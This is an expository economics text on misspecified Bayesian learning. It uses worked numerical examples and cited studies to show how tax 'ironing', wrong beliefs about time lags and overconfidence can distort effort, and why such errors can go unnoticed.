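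Esponda and Pouzo compare this worker with one who thinks the tax is a fixed amount plus a constant share of any income. This belief is also false, but it leads the second worker to estimate the tax rate by dividing the difference in tax between good and bad years by the difference in income. This gives the true marginal rate at the current effort, so the worker ends up at the best effort, 0.714. A wrong model therefore doesn't distort effort if its slope is right at the effort the person chooses.

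### How people read tax schedules

Liebman and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Schmeduling*, use "ironing" to mean treating one's average tax rate as the rate on the next dollar. In their example, someone who earns $80,000 and pays $16,005 in tax behaves as if the rate were a constant 20%, although the next dollar is taxed at 30%. They do not assume that everyone errs this much, and note that the same earner might instead estimate the rate at 25%.

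They suggest several reasons why experience would not correct this. The tax bill arrives long after the work, and it combines the results of many decisions, such as how much each spouse works and whether to sell assets. Tax rates and family circumstances also change from year to year, so a household can rarely compare two bills that differ only because of effort. Comparing bills with friends helps little because they face different rates. Payslips add to the problem by showing gross and net pay side by side, which can lead workers to calculate an average tax rate.

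Interviews with taxpayers in Britain, Italy, Sweden and the United States had already shown widespread confusion about marginal rates. In a 1995 experiment, de Bartolome asked people to make decisions using a tax table like the official American one. According to *Nonlinear Pricing with Misspecified and Arbitrary Perception of the Marginal Price* (2021), at least as many used the average rate as the true marginal rate. The paper also describes evidence that consumers respond to average rather than marginal prices.

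In *Measuring "Schmeduling"*, Rees-Jones and Taubinsky (2020) measured ironing more directly by paying people for accurate forecasts of the US federal income tax due. Their preferred estimate is that 43% of people iron, meaning they treat their average tax rate as their marginal rate. They found no sign of the opposite shortcut of applying the marginal rate to all income.

These forecasts show what people believe about taxes, but not whether the belief changes how much they work. Behaviour is harder to interpret. Many tax schedules have kinks, where the marginal rate jumps, and people who understood them should often earn just up to the kink, but few do. Liebman and Zeckhauser point out that ironing would explain this, but so would a labour supply that hardly responds to taxes.

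The American child tax credit offers a cleaner test, because losing it raises a family's tax bill by a fixed sum without changing its marginal rate. A family that understood this would, if anything, work slightly more to replace the money. A family that irons would mistake the higher average rate for a higher marginal rate and work less. Liebman and Zeckhauser found signs of ironing when the credit began in 1998. *Should the Average Tax Rate Be Marginalized?* adds a learning model in which families revise their belief about this year's marginal rate after an unexpected change in last year's average rate. It tests the model on families who gain or lose eligibility for the credit on predictable dates. Household labour income responds to the loss of the credit, and neither the lost money nor difficulty in borrowing explains the response.

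Many people therefore hold the worker's wrong model, and some seem to act on it. The size of the mistake is less certain, and in the worked example even complete ironing reduced the worker's payoff by only 3%.

### Misjudged delays

A model can also be wrong about how long actions take to have an effect. Exercise takes weeks to improve fitness and research takes years to produce a product, but people often credit or blame whatever they did most recently. *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags* (Li and Pei, 2020) studies a person who is willing to learn what each action achieves but is certain of the wrong delay between action and result.

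If the person settles on one action, this error does no lasting harm to what they learn. For someone who trains equally hard every week, it makes no difference whether they credit today's fitness to this week's training or last month's. The person learns the action's true effect, and Li and Pei prove that the best action is the only one such a person can settle on.

Trouble begins when the action keeps changing. In one of Li and Pei's examples, each result depends on what the person did the week before, but the person thinks it depends on what they did this week. One of two actions is better because it doubles the chance of a rare success. Nearly all weeks bring no success, only one of two signals that have no value in themselves, which we can call green and red. The better action nearly always leads to green and the worse one to red. The person considers three hypotheses:

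| Hypothesis | Ordinary signals | Which action brings more successes |
|---|---|---|
| True | Green after the better action, red after the worse | The better one |
| False, "mostly red" | Two thirds red, whatever the person does | The better one |
| False, "mostly green" | Two thirds green, whatever the person does | The worse one |

Suppose the person takes the better action. They see green signals, which support the "mostly green" hypothesis, so they switch to the worse action. They then see red signals, which support the "mostly red" hypothesis, so they switch back. This continues indefinitely, with a switch every few weeks.

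The true hypothesis would explain all of this, but the person rejects it because they are wrong about the delay. In the first week after each switch, the signal still reflects the previous action. The person therefore sees green while taking the worse action, which would be almost impossible if the true hypothesis and the wrong delay were both correct, so the probability they assign to the true hypothesis drops sharply. It recovers somewhat while the action stays the same, but the next switch comes before it can recover fully. As a result, the person takes the better action only about half the time. Li and Pei prove that in other cases the share of time spent on the better action can be as close to zero as one likes.

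When effort lowers utility now, a wrong belief about the delay before its benefit can distort the choice even after the person has learned the true effect. Suppose effort lowers utility by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 five periods later, and the person values each period at 90% of the one before. The benefit is worth 0.59 today, so the effort is worthwhile. Someone who believes that the delay is ten periods values the benefit at 0.35 and makes no effort. As long as effort stays constant, the person cannot learn the true delay from the results.

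Underestimating a delay can be just as damaging inside an organisation. Li and Pei cite research by Repenning and Sterman on "capability traps", in which staff work hard on production and spend less time on research and maintenance. Output then falls, because the neglected work would have raised it only later.

Ghosh (2024), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, analyses another mistake about timing. A person repeatedly chooses how hard to work on a task. Each outcome depends partly on the previous one, but the person believes that only ability matters. In the long run, they mistake the lingering effects of earlier successes and failures for ability, and choose their effort accordingly.

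### When choices settle

A Berk–Nash equilibrium is a point where learning could stop, but it may not stop there. If a person's action does converge, however, its limit must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Once the action has almost stopped changing, nearly all new data come from it, so the person's beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that fit those data best. If some other action were better under every such belief, the person would eventually switch to it, and the action would not have converged.

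The reverse does not hold, because an equilibrium may depend on a belief that the person has no particular reason to hold. In the first section, three pairs of ability and return fitted the results at an effort of 1 equally well, but that effort was best only under the true pair. An effort of 1 is therefore an equilibrium for an open-minded person only if they happen to believe the true pair. If they lean towards another pair, they will move to a different effort.

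A "uniformly strict" equilibrium excludes such cases. It requires the action to be the only best choice under every belief that fits its results as well as possible. For problems with finitely many actions and results, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack proved in 2021 that an equilibrium is uniformly strict if and only if anyone who starts with beliefs close enough to the best-fitting ones will, with high probability, end up taking that action forever, however patient they are. The worker who believes in a proportional tax is in a uniformly strict equilibrium if incomes come in fixed steps that include 0.833, because only one tax rate fits the bills at that income, and under that rate only that income is best.

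Learning settles more reliably when effort can vary continuously. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021), in *Convergence in models of misspecified learning*, prove that belief and action converge with probability one if a single number can summarise the person's belief and some technical conditions hold. They look at the average surprise, the difference between what the person infers from new results and what they already believe. Belief can settle only where the average surprise is zero and where any small departure produces surprises that push it back.

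In the taxpayer example, a worker who believes the rate is 10% earns 0.9, sees a rate of 18% and revises the belief upwards. A worker who believes it is 25% earns 0.75, sees a rate of 15% and revises the belief downwards. These revisions move both beliefs towards 16.7%.

A person with a wrong model may settle on one of several beliefs. In an example from Heidhues and colleagues, a farmer with a wrong model of how fertiliser works may end up overestimating or underestimating its effectiveness, depending on early results. In both cases the farmer underestimates the fertiliser's return after costs.

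Even a tiny error in the model can keep a person's beliefs from settling on the truth. Esponda and Pouzo's chapter describes an example by Frick, Iijima and Ishii in which a person tests whether their talent is modest or great. Suppose success has a base chance of 30%, to which a modest talent adds 0.1 per unit of effort and a great talent adds 0.5. The person's talent is modest, and they wrongly think the base chance is 29%.

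As this person becomes surer of how talented they are, they put less effort into the test. At an effort of 0.02, they succeed 30.2% of the time. Because they have the base chance wrong, they expect 29.2% if their talent is modest and 30% if it is great, so the false hypothesis, that it is great, fits better. If they are nearly certain that their talent is modest, the results push their belief away from the truth. If they are nearly certain that it is great, the same results keep their belief there. The error of one percentage point matters so much because the low effort has shrunk the difference between the two predictions to 0.8 points.

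### A price that never settles

Sometimes no single action is an equilibrium, and then the person's action cannot converge. Yaw Nyarko gave the classic example in 1991. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, a monopolist with no costs chooses between a price of 2, at which it sells 34 units on average, and a price of 10, at which it sells 2. Average profit is therefore 68 at the low price and 20 at the high price.

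The monopolist does not know this and believes that average sales follow a straight line, a − b × price. The line through the true averages has a = 42 and b = 4, but the monopolist considers only values of a between 33 and 40 and of b between 3 and 3.5, and so underestimates how sharply sales fall as the price rises.

The monopolist keeps switching between the two prices because the sales at each one make the other look more profitable. At the low price, the line that fits the sales of 34 has a = 40 and b = 3. It predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for a revenue of 100, so the monopolist raises the price. At the high price, many lines fit the sales of 2, and they all predict sales between 26.8 and 30 at the low price, for a revenue of at least 53.6, so the monopolist lowers the price again.

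In the only equilibrium, the monopolist mixes between the two prices, charging the high one 1/36 of the time. The best-fitting line then has a = 40 and b = 10/3. It predicts revenue of 66.7 at either price, so neither looks better to the monopolist. It also predicts sales of 33.3 at the low price and 6.7 at the high one, but the true averages are 34 and 2. The monopolist's average revenue is 66.7, about 2% less than if it always charged the low price of 2.

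Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, interpret the fraction as a long-run frequency, because this monopolist never chooses a price at random. The best-fitting line makes the high price look best if it has made up less than one thirty-sixth of past prices, and the low price look best if it has made up more. The frequency of the high price therefore converges to one thirty-sixth, although the price keeps changing. A worker whose model makes rest look best after hard work, and hard work look best after rest, would alternate between them in the same way.

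Esponda and colleagues also show that when hypotheses fit the data equally well, the actions a person alternates between may rest on different beliefs. For example, someone who bets on a fair coin but considers only a 0.25 or 0.75 chance of heads will bet on heads in some periods and tails in others, each time nearly certain that the coin favors that side.

### What patience and experiments change

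Patience makes a person with a sound model less likely to give up wrongly, but it can keep a person with a wrong model from ever settling on an action. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack showed in 2017 that a patient learner may always see a benefit in experimenting, and so keep changing actions where a myopic learner would settle on one.

Experiments can also have this effect when learners are not patient. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies learners who use Thompson sampling, which means they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, with the probability they currently assign to it, and act as if it were true. Their beliefs can fail to converge because beliefs, actions and evidence keep influencing one another.

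Patience has less effect on where a person ends up. Suppose the frequencies of a patient person's actions converge, and all the best-fitting hypotheses predict the same results for those actions. The person then expects to learn nothing more from those actions, and has no reason to choose differently from a myopic person. The limit is an ordinary Berk–Nash equilibrium.

Even someone whose model includes the truth can stay wrong because their actions settle down. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) examines people who choose their actions from their beliefs by a fixed, smooth rule. As they learn, their actions vary less, and the remaining variation provides too little information to correct the errors they still have. For almost every such rule, they end up with a wrong belief with probability one.

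Deliberate variation would help these people, but it can make things worse for someone with a wrong model. Suppose the worker who believes the tax is proportional experiments by earning only 0.5 every other year. The worker pays 10% of income in tax in those years and averages that rate with the rate from the other years. The estimated rate falls from 16.7% to 13.6%, so in the years between experiments the worker raises income from 0.833 to 0.864, even further above the best level of 0.714.

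## Why can overconfidence lower effort?

The worker in the tax example misunderstood how pay depends on effort. People can also misjudge their own ability. Someone who overrates it gets worse results than they expect, and if they never doubt their ability, they have to explain the shortfall some other way. If they conclude that effort brings less than they thought, they will work less. Heidhues and colleagues built their 2018 model around this kind of mistake.

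### The model

In every period the person chooses an action e and produces output equal to Q(e, A, Φ) plus noise. A is their true ability, and Φ is an unknown feature of their circumstances, which in the case of effort is the return. They know the function Q and update their belief about Φ by Bayes' rule, but they are certain that their ability is ã, which is higher than A. When they choose e, they consider only the current period.

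The model makes five assumptions about Q:

- Output rises with ability and with Φ.
- There is always exactly one best action, because each increase in e adds less than the one before.
- The best action rises with Φ.
- The best action falls with ability or does not depend on it.
- Whatever the person does, some value of φ reconciles their average output with the ability they think they have.

The result depends mostly on the fourth assumption. Let Q_ea be the amount by which one more unit of ability changes what extra effort adds to output, and let Q_eφ be the corresponding amount for φ. The model requires Q_eφ to be positive and Q_ea to be zero or negative.

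A person who believes φ chooses the action e*(φ) that is best under that belief. The surprise function gives the difference between what they then get on average and what they expect:

surprise(φ) = Q(e*(φ), A, Φ) − Q(e*(φ), ã, φ).

The evidence lowers φ when the surprise is negative and raises it when the surprise is positive. A belief is stable when the surprise is zero. A stable belief and the action it leads to form a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

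### How effort falls

In the effort model from the first section, output is (A + e)Φ, the cost of effort is e²/2, and the true values are A = 1 and Φ = 1. A person who believes that A is ã = 2 and that Φ is φ chooses e = φ. They expect an output of (2 + φ)φ and produce 1 + φ on average, so the surprise (average output minus expected output) is 1 − φ − φ².

If they start with the correct belief, φ = 1, they expect 3 and get 2, so the surprise is −1. At φ = 0.5, the surprise is +0.25. It is zero at φ = 0.618, the only stable belief.

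To see how they get there, suppose they keep each level of effort until their belief has settled, and only then choose again.

| Effort | Average output | Payoff after the cost of effort | Return that explains the output if ã = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2/3 = 0.667 |
| 0.667 | 1.667 | 1.444 | 1.667/2.667 = 0.625 |
| 0.625 | 1.625 | 1.430 | 1.625/2.625 = 0.619 |
| 0.618 (limit) | 1.618 | 1.427 | 0.618 |

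The first step is an ordinary misreading of a disappointing result, and the later steps happen because the person acts on that misreading. They now believe the return to effort is 0.667, so when they cut their effort by a third of a unit, they expect to lose 0.222 units of output. They lose 0.333 instead. They take this second disappointment as further evidence that effort brings little, and cut their effort again.

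This is self-defeating learning. If an employer had fixed the person's effort at 1, the person would have kept a belief of 0.667 and the full payoff of 1.5. They would also have predicted that payoff correctly, so they could have chosen correctly between this job and another. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, under the five assumptions, an overconfident person who is free to adjust always ends up with a worse belief than one whose action is fixed at or above the best level.

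An underconfident person makes the opposite mistake. Someone with ã = 0.5 does better than expected at e = 1, infers a return of 1.333 and raises their effort to match. The extra effort then adds less than they expected, so they lower their estimate to 1.273. The estimate then rises slightly to 1.282 and settles near 1.281. This person still works too hard, but the results of their extra effort partly correct the mistake.

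Underconfidence still leads to the larger loss in this example. The person with ã = 0.5 loses 0.039 per period, while someone who overrates their ability by the same half unit settles at an effort of 0.781 and loses 0.024. All these losses are small, at most 5% of the possible payoff.

### When the harm is large

The harm can be much greater in other settings. Suppose a manager decides how much freedom to give a subordinate. The right amount, φ, depends on how motivated the subordinate is, and average output is

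a + φ − k|e − φ|,

where a is the manager's ability, e is the freedom the manager gives and k is the cost of each unit of mismatch. (Heidhues and colleagues use a smooth loss, but straight lines make the sums easier.) The manager always chooses e = φ and so expects no mismatch. Let the true values of ability and motivation both be 0, and let ã = 1 and k = 0.9.

If the manager has to keep e at 0, average output is 0 and the manager's belief about the subordinate settles at −0.53. If the manager can adjust e, the belief settles at −10 and average output is −9, a loss nine times as large as the original error about ability.

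The manager at first expects an output of 1 and gets 0. Each time the belief falls by one unit, the manager expects one unit less, but acting on the lower belief also reduces actual output by 0.9. The gap between the two therefore closes by only 0.1, so the belief has to fall by ten units before expectations match results. If each action again lasts until belief has settled, the belief has fallen only about half that distance after thirteen revisions.

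For an underconfident manager with ã = −1, both effects narrow the gap between expected and real output. Each unit of extra faith in the subordinate raises expected output by 1 and lowers real output by 0.9, so the gap shrinks by 1.9. The belief stops at +0.53 and the loss is 0.47. If this manager had to keep e at 0, the belief would reach +10. Being able to change e therefore makes this manager's belief much more accurate, whereas it makes the overconfident manager's much less accurate.

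We might expect people to be more careful to get things right when mistakes cost more. In this model, higher stakes make an overconfident person's error worse:

| Cost of mismatch k | Overconfident: final belief | Overconfident: loss | Underconfident: final belief | Underconfident: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.1 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | −10 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
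| 0.99 | −100 | 99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This happens because a higher k makes real output fall almost as fast as the manager's expectations do. Heidhues and colleagues prove the general result that if two tasks have the same best action and best attainable output, the person's belief ends up further from the truth in the task where departures from the best action reduce output more. In the effort example, doubling the loss from every departure lowers the stable belief from 0.618 to 0.577 and raises the resulting loss from 0.073 to 0.179.

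They also prove that with a symmetric loss of this kind, an underconfident person never loses more than the amount by which they underrate themselves, while an overconfident person's loss has no such limit.

The story resembles what the management writers Manzoni and Barsoux called the "set-up-to-fail syndrome". A manager who is disappointed by a subordinate increases control and assigns duller work, the subordinate loses motivation, and the manager tightens control further. Heidhues and colleagues offer this as an illustration, but such a spiral could also start without overconfidence, for example if the manager misjudged the subordinate.

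Overconfidence may also last longer than underconfidence when people can switch to a competing model. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) adapts the 2018 setting to allow such switching. Overconfidence of any size can then persist, while underconfidence persists only if its size falls within certain separate ranges. This would be a reason to see more overconfidence than underconfidence, even if people were equally likely to start with either.

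### Giving up a good task

In the model, overconfident people take on too much at first but may later give up tasks they should have kept. This contrasts with their reputation for persisting too long.

In the effort example, the person with ã = 2 at first expects a payoff of 2.5. If another job would pay 2, they should take it, since their present task can pay at most 1.5, but they stay, at least for a while. Now suppose the other job pays 1.45. A realistic person would stay and earn 1.5. The overconfident person also stays at first, but they expect 1.556 from the task after the first revision in the table and only 1.445 after the second, so they then leave for the worse job.

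They leave because they overrate themselves. Their pessimism about the return eventually outweighs their optimism about their ability. This could not happen if they kept their effort at 1. Heidhues and colleagues show that when the alternative is in this range and people start out nearly certain about the task, an overconfident person almost surely leaves for good eventually, while a realistic person almost surely never leaves.

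If the alternative also rewards ability, the overconfident person overrates it too. They may then move from one demanding task to the next, each time expecting better circumstances, and finally settle for something in which ability hardly matters. Each move also gives them new circumstances to learn about, which could delay their discovery that they are less able than they think.

There is little evidence for this prediction, and Heidhues and colleagues found no direct test of it. They point out that studies mostly find overconfident chief executives starting new projects, such as mergers and innovations, rather than persisting with old ones. But we would also expect people who simply overrate their chances to favor new projects.

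### When the error does no harm

In the first section's example, only the sum of ability and the return mattered, so overconfidence did not distort effort in the long run. The same holds when only their product matters. Suppose output is aφe, the true values of a and φ are again 1, and the person believes ã = 2. They start out believing that φ = 1, so they think an extra unit of effort adds 2 to output and choose e = 2, which is twice the best level. They expect an output of 4 and get 2. They conclude that φ = 0.5, which makes the product ãφ equal to 1, and reduce their effort to the correct level, even though they are now wrong about both a and φ.

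Heidhues and colleagues prove that an overconfident person is guaranteed to end up acting correctly essentially only in cases like these, where only a sum, product or other combination of the two unknowns matters. The data then cannot separate the two unknowns. Statisticians usually treat this as a problem, but here it protects the person, because a mistake about one unknown can completely cancel a mistake about the other.

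### What the results depend on

So far we have assumed that the person's belief reaches the stable point. Heidhues and colleagues prove that it does so with probability one if the person is myopic, the five assumptions hold, there is only one stable belief, and changes in effort, ability and the unknown have bounded effects on output. The effort example meets this last condition if effort and the return have upper limits.

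The proof repeatedly narrows the range of possible beliefs from both sides. In the effort example, suppose we know only that the person's effort stays between 0 and 1. The results of such efforts support a believed return between 0.5 and 0.667. In the long run, effort must therefore also stay between 0.5 and 0.667, and the results then support a believed return between 0.6 and 0.625. The next round narrows the range to between 0.615 and 0.619, and further rounds leave only 0.618.

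Planning ahead does not necessarily help. A second theorem covers people who plan ahead, provided that output is linear in the unknown, as it is in the effort example. Someone sure of their ability then treats every result as a noisy measurement of the return, whatever effort they made, so they eventually become certain of their answer and end up where the myopic person does. Ghosh proves that in a far-sighted version of the model, greater overconfidence lowers equilibrium effort. In the myopic example, effort settles at 0.781 for ã = 1.5, at 0.618 for ã = 2 and at 0.414 for ã = 3.

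The same result can arise even when people are willing to doubt their ability. Heidhues and colleagues also consider someone who starts with an open mind about it but sees their own contribution too favourably. Married couples show this kind of bias when they estimate how much of various household chores they each do, since their answers typically add up to more than 100%. In the manager example, suppose the manager observes total output and a measure of their own contribution relative to the subordinate's, and unknowingly inflates the second by 2. The manager takes the average of the two measures as a fair estimate of ability, but it is too high by 1. The manager therefore comes to believe ã = 1, and the belief about the subordinate again ends at −10.

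Even unbiased observation may not correct these beliefs. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* studies a person who can revise their view of their own ability. If they start out nearly certain of the overconfident person's stable belief, they will probably stay near it, under mild conditions on how they choose their actions. The obstacle is again that effort varies too little, which the next section discusses.

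### The case for confidence

Much of the economic literature instead concludes that confidence makes people work harder. The argument assumes that ability and effort are complements, meaning that effort adds more to output when ability is higher. Someone who overrates their ability then also overrates the return to their effort.

Bénabou and Tirole argue in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002) that confidence is valuable to people with imperfect willpower because it raises their effort. Suppose output is ability times effort, true ability is 1, and effort e really costs e²/2 but feels twice as costly when the time comes to work. A person who knows their ability makes an effort of 0.5 and gets a payoff of 0.375. Someone who believes their ability is 2 makes the best effort, 1, and gets 0.5, because overestimating their ability offsets the exaggerated cost. But someone who believes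 their ability is 4 makes an effort of 2 and gets a payoff of 0. Bénabou and Tirole likewise weigh the benefits of confidence against the risks of too much of it.

*Overconfidence and gender gaps in career outcomes* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2025) models workers who compete for promotion. In the model, overconfident workers work harder, which also builds their skills. They win promotion more often, although those who are promoted have lower ability on average.

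People may not actually behave this way. Someone who only wants to reach a target may relax if they think they are good at the task, and work harder to compensate if they are less confident. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Looking at the Bright Side*, tested the two possibilities with 180 participants in Bonn. Participants dragged sliders on a screen to their midpoints by eye and earned 5 cents for each one placed correctly, but they could not tell exactly how well they were doing.

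Of the 176 participants in the analysis, 166 were overconfident. On average, these people placed 18% of the sliders correctly but believed they had placed about 50% correctly. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch then told a randomly chosen half of the participants their true scores, and let everyone decide how many more screens to work on, up to 20. Among the overconfident, those who learned their scores lowered their average estimate to 23% and did an average of 13 more screens, compared with 16 for the others.

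The experiment therefore supports the view that confidence motivates people, at least in this task. The true effect may be larger, because many participants reached the limit of 20 screens. Once Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch accounted for beliefs, receiving the information had no clear effect of its own, so there is no clear sign that disappointment also discouraged people. The drop in effort was not necessarily bad for the participants, because at a success rate of 18%, a screen of 11 sliders earns about 10 cents, not the 27 cents they had expected.

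In *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024) changed participants' confidence without giving anyone accurate information. They gave 240 participants, mostly students in Lausanne, either an easy or a hard general knowledge quiz. Each participant's rank among twelve people who took the quiz then determined how much they earned for their team by catching falling balls in a computer game. People tend to think they did better than others on an easy quiz and worse than others on a hard one. Participants overrated their rank by 1.2 places on average after the easy quiz and underrated it by about half a place after the hard one.

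Each click to move the tray and catch the balls cost money, so the number of clicks measured effort. The group with the easy quiz made 24.4 clicks per round and the other group 20.1, a difference of 21%. The difference disappeared once Bruhin and colleagues controlled for people's beliefs about their ability, as expected if the quiz changed effort by changing confidence. Team revenue was 6% higher after the easy quiz and individual payoffs 4% higher, but these differences could have been due to chance.

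### Which effect wins

These experiments do not contradict the 2018 model, because they leave out the step that makes effort fall. The participants knew how their ability and effort would turn into money, so they could not blame a bad result on an unknown return. In the ball game, they also knew their partner's true ability. The experiments therefore show how confidence affects effort when people are unsure only of their own ability. Experiments described later in this report add a second unknown.

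When both are in doubt, two effects compete. Suppose a person raises their opinion of their own ability by one unit. To explain the same output, they have to lower φ by Q_a/Q_φ, where Q_a and Q_φ are the amounts that one more unit of ability and of φ add to output. The higher ability changes their view of what extra effort adds by Q_ea. The lower φ changes it by −Q_eφ × Q_a/Q_φ. Ba and Gindin (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Model of Misspecified Learning with Overconfidence*, note that the direction of the change in effort depends on the sign of the sum,

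Q_ea − Q_eφ × Q_a/Q_φ.

Overconfidence lowers effort in the long run if this expression is negative and raises it if the expression is positive. The 2018 model assumes that Q_ea is zero or negative, which guarantees that overconfidence lowers long-run effort. Complementarity alone does not guarantee that overconfidence raises effort, because the first term must also be larger than the term subtracted from it.

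The table compares four output formulas for a person with ã = 2 when the true values are A = 1 and Φ = 1 and effort costs e²/2. The person starts with the correct belief about φ.

| Average output | Best effort | Effort at first | Effort once belief has settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a + e)φ | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| (a + e)φ + 0.1ae | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.82 |
| aφe | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ae + φ | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, ability and effort are complements, but only weakly. The person starts by working too hard, as Bénabou and Tirole would expect, and ends up working too little, as in the 2018 model. A short experiment would therefore find that confidence raises effort, while a long one could find the reverse. In the last row, φ is a fixed bonus or penalty from circumstances that doesn't depend on effort. The overconfident person blames their poor results on circumstances and keeps working too hard.

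Whether overconfidence lowers effort therefore depends on what people blame for disappointing results. A student who blames an unfair examiner for taking ten marks off every paper has no reason to study less, but one who decides that the examiner doesn't reward preparation has a reason to. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that the second kind of inference may help to explain why many people underestimate the returns to a college education, but say that more research is needed to confirm this.

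### Overconfident teammates

People who work together also produce part of each other's evidence. Ba and Gindin extend the 2018 model to two people who each overrate their own ability. In one example, two engineers work on parts of the same project without knowing how good it is. Effort has a higher return when the project is good, and each engineer benefits from the other's work.

Suppose each engineer's average payoff is

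(own effort + 0.5 × other's effort) × quality + own ability + 0.2 × own effort × other's effort − (own effort)²/2.

The true quality is 1, so if each engineer responds to the other in their own interest, both should work at 1.25. But each overrates their own ability by 0.3. If the second engineer has to keep working at 1.25, the first comes to believe that the quality is 0.82, works at 1.07 and loses 0.016. If both can adjust, they come to believe that the quality is 0.8 and work at 1, and each loses 0.206, about thirteen times as much.

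The second engineer's lower effort hurts the first in two ways. It directly reduces the first engineer's payoff, which accounts for most of the extra loss. It also makes the first engineer's belief about the project less accurate. An engineer who overrates their ability by 0.3 sees 0.3 less output than expected and blames the project. When the two engineers work less, that shortfall is divided over fewer units of work, so the first engineer infers a lower return on each unit. Ba and Gindin call this mutually reinforcing learning.

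The opposite can happen when one person's effort makes the other's less useful. Two venture capital firms that invest in the same new industry compete for the same returns. If the first is overconfident, it gets disappointing results, loses faith in the industry and invests less. This leaves more of the returns for the second firm, which invests more. With more money invested, a smaller error about the industry is enough to explain the second firm's own disappointment, so its belief moves closer to the truth.

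In a team, a little overconfidence can leave everyone better off. People who share the benefits of their work usually do too little of it, because part of the gain goes to others. If a poor project calls for more effort, overconfident engineers will underrate the project and work harder to save it. Each gains from the other's extra work, and if the error is small, this gain exceeds the loss from their own mistake. An overconfident person working alone cannot gain this way. In the 2023 published version of the paper, Ba and Gindin also cover people who blame their partner's ability instead of the project.

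Bruhin and colleagues looked for one such link between teammates. In their game, a player should have worked harder with an overconfident partner, because the partner's extra effort made the player's own effort more valuable. The players could see their partner's true ability and what the partner believed about it, but they did not respond to the difference. If people in real teams are equally inattentive, part of the feedback between teammates will be weaker than in the theory.

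### An evaluator who misjudges a worker

One person's wrong belief can affect another person's effort. In *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, as the first section described, a fixed wrong belief about a worker's ability distorts what others infer about the worker's effort. An evaluator who holds such a belief also decides how closely to assess the worker. Closer assessment makes results a better guide to ability, so employers reward good results more, and the worker has more reason to make an effort.

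In a simple case, output is ability plus Φe plus noise, where e is the worker's effort and Φ is the return to effort, whose true value is 1. The worker receives a share h of any extra output as reward, and h is larger when assessment is closer. The worker chooses e = hΦ. Assessment takes resources, and an evaluator finds more of it worthwhile when they think the worker's effort is more productive, so suppose they set h = φ²/2, where φ is their estimate of the return. An evaluator who is right about the worker's ability will learn the true return and set h = 0.5, and the worker will choose an effort of 0.5.

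| Evaluator's error about ability | Believed return φ | Worker's true effort | Effort the evaluator infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low by 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Too high by 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The evaluator credits the underrated worker's results to productive effort and so assesses this worker more closely, which leads the worker to work harder. The overrated worker's results are disappointing, so the evaluator loses interest in assessing this worker, who then works less. The evaluator also uses a wrong estimate of the return to effort to guess how hard people work, which makes the difference in effort look even larger than it is. If employers pay only for ability, the underrated worker earns less despite working harder.

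As in the 2018 model, overrating someone is the more dangerous mistake. An evaluator who underrates the worker assesses more closely, which increases the part of output that comes from effort, so a smaller error about the return can explain the results. An evaluator who overrates the worker assesses more loosely, which reduces that part, so explaining the results takes a larger error. If the evaluator overrates the worker by 0.12, the believed return settles at 0.77. At 0.13, it keeps falling until it reaches the lowest return the evaluator considers possible.

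Closer assessment reduces the distortion in both cases. If assessment became easy enough for the evaluator to set h = 0.8φ², overrating the worker by 0.1 would give a believed return of 0.92 instead of 0.85. The evaluator would still be just as wrong about the worker's ability, but the worker's effort would make up more of the output, and the error would distort the evaluator's view of that effort less.

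## Why does the learner not notice that the model is wrong?

Once an overconfident person's effort has settled, their output on average exactly matches what they expect, so they don't see the most obvious sign of a mistake, a gap between the two. But a careful person could still look for subtler signs in a long record of results, or come across a better explanation of those results.

### A check that misses the error

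Heidhues and colleagues describe a strict check. The person subtracts the average output their settled belief predicts from each result in an endless record, and treats the remainder as luck. They then compare the distribution of this inferred luck with the true distribution of the noise, which they know. They can also make this comparison for any series of periods fixed in advance, such as every tenth one. Heidhues and colleagues prove that if belief and effort have converged, the two distributions match, so the person finds no reason to doubt their ability.

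In the effort example, the person who believes their ability is 2 comes to believe that the return is 0.618 and settles on an effort of 0.618. At that effort, they expect an average output of 1.618, which is also the average they get. The variation around that average that they attribute to luck really is due to luck, so no test of these results can reveal the error.

At any other effort e, the true average differs from the prediction by

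(1 + e) − (2 + e) × 0.618 = 0.382 × (e − 0.618).

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the person uses a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, they need about (2.8/gap)² results at that effort.

| Effort | Predicted average output | True average output | Results needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.545 | 1.5 | 3,900 |
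| 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.618 | No number is enough |
| 0.7 | 1.669 | 1.7 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 1.854 | 2 | 370 |
| 2 | 2.472 | 3 | 28 |

The learner can detect the error only by varying their effort. But even at an effort of 1, someone who gets one result a week would need about seven years to detect it. They would also expect to lose 0.073 per period by working at 1, or about 27 over the whole trial, when in fact they would gain that much. A trial at an effort of 2 would be shorter, but the expected total loss would be the same, because the expected loss per period rises by the same factor as the number of periods falls.

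These figures assume that the person already has a very long record at an effort of 0.618. Someone starting from scratch would need about 850 results at each effort, 0.618 and 1, and would then have to compare the two averages. On their own, the results at an effort of 1 fit an ability of 2 with a return of 0.667. The person sees the contradiction only on noticing that no single return explains both averages.

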